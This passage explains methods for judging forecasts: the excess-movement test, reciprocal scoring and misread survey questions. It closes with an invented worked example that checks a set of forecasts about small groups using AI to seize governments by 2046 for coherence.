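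Suppose someone says 50%, then 90%, then 50%, then 90%. Each change is 0.4, so total movement is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. The total movement is three times what the fall in uncertainty warrants.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 world events for the Good Judgment Project. On average, people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they could explain the whole excess only if they were implausibly large, typically about 13 percentage points when a forecaster's real belief was 50%.

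Excess movement also seems to be a habit. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much when the smallest trades were excluded. Individual overreactions may partly cancel out in a market.

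The excess can be much larger elsewhere. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that Americans' beliefs about their future wages moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty warranted. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests a possible reason, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Much of the news about AI is weak evidence about who will hold power in 2045, so forecasters who revise their views after every product launch may be especially prone to overreact.

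One person's path is weak evidence, however, because the rule holds only on average. A rational forecaster at 50% has up to a 5/9 chance of moving to 90% next, and from there up to a 1/5 chance of moving back to 50%. The chance of going from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again can therefore be as high as 5/9 × 1/5 × 5/9, or about 6%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take nine swings between 50% and 90%.

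The test works better with many series of forecasts. In simulations of people who moderately overreacted to evidence, it detected the error 10% of the time with ten series and 62% with a hundred. But it almost never detected people who started from a wrong belief and then reasoned correctly. Someone who says every month that they are 95% sure diffuse control is safer passes the test, because neither their forecast nor their uncertainty changes.

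Small probabilities are a problem here too. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the forecasts in a dataset have a total movement of at least 3. A forecaster who alternates between 5% and 10% adds 0.0025 to that total with each change, and so would need 1,200 changes to reach 3. The test is therefore better suited to questions on which people's forecasts change a lot, such as whether a government will nationalize its AI companies, than to the risk of extinction.

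### Predicting what other people will predict

Researchers can't yet score a forecast about 2100, but they can immediately score a prediction of what other forecasters will say about it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

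Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers encourages honesty only if they expect honesty from one another. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over a century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the others always does careful research, and they expect careful researchers to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do the research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the natural meeting point if all the teams expect the others to aim for it.

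Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One randomly assigned group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the control group.

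The method therefore made people forecast more carefully, at least on questions whose outcomes were less than a month away. Those results don't establish whether it improves forecasts about distant or unprecedented events, where everyone on a panel may make the same mistake.

A second study used questions that can't be resolved. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many American lives each of 13 policies would save if the government adopted it immediately. Asking about immediate adoption avoids confounding, as does the coin toss imagined earlier for a merger of AI projects. Reciprocal scoring could give forecasters a reason to think hard about such a merger too.

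The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had not communicated. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000 compared with an official count of just under 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most of those studied.

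The main objection is that the method rewards consensus. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 20% chance but expects the other team to say 5% scores best by saying 5%. After the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 participants who answered a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Karger and colleagues think large teams can reduce the problem when it comes from private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help when everyone has read the same articles and drawn the same wrong conclusion, so a camp that is unanimous and badly overconfident would get perfect scores.

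In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that careful thinkers see less danger, or that participants with low estimates had an advantage because most others' estimates were also low. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views may find others easier to predict. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend trusting scores for predicting others' views only if they prove useful in other ways, such as predicting what happens. So far, the tournament's resolved questions show no link between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

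Questions about other people's views are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert AI panel what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best matched events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's white paper at first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how much these two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expert should then answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

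At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected the wording of its report and explained that it had wanted a question it could score. titotal recommends also asking people directly what they believe. Otherwise, an answer of 50% could mean that someone thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or that they think the panel will answer at random.

### Testing one set of claims about AI power

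The following forecasts are invented and written as if by an advocate of diffuse control. A "seizure" means that a small group uses AI to take control of a major country's government.

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A seizure in any given year from 2027 to 2046, if there has been none before | 2% |
| A seizure by the end of 2046 | 80% |
| Control of AI is concentrated on January 1, 2030 | 50% |
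| A seizure by the end of 2046 if control is concentrated on that date | 90% |
| A seizure by the end of 2046 if it is not | 30% |

A rival who favors concentrated control gives a seizure of power by the end of 2046 a 20% chance, while the first forecaster gives it 80%. Whatever happens, one of them will get a Brier score of 0.64 and the other 0.04, where lower is better. Their average will be 0.34, compared with 0.25 if both had said 50%. If they have already shared their evidence, private information can't explain their disagreement.

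The advocate's own numbers also conflict. The advocate forecasts 80%, but a 2% risk each year for 20 years comes to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With a 50% chance of concentration, the conditional forecasts imply 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. Keeping the 80% would mean raising the yearly risk to about 7.7% and the chance of concentration to about 83%.

Suppose the advocate also said 50% in January, 80% in April, 50% in July and 80% in October. The squares of these changes add up to a movement of 0.27, while uncertainty fell by only 0.09. This suggests overreaction, although a rational forecaster could follow the same path with a probability of up to 16%. The rival, who said 20% every time, shows no excess movement but may have ignored the news.

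If the advocate lowers the overall forecast to the 60% implied by the conditional forecasts, the penalty for disagreeing with the rival falls from 0.09 to 0.04. The yearly risk would have to rise to about 4.5%. The advocate could still say that concentrated control triples the risk, from 30% to 90%. The rival could say that it lowers the risk from 90% to 30% and, with an even chance of concentration, also reach a coherent overall forecast of 60%.
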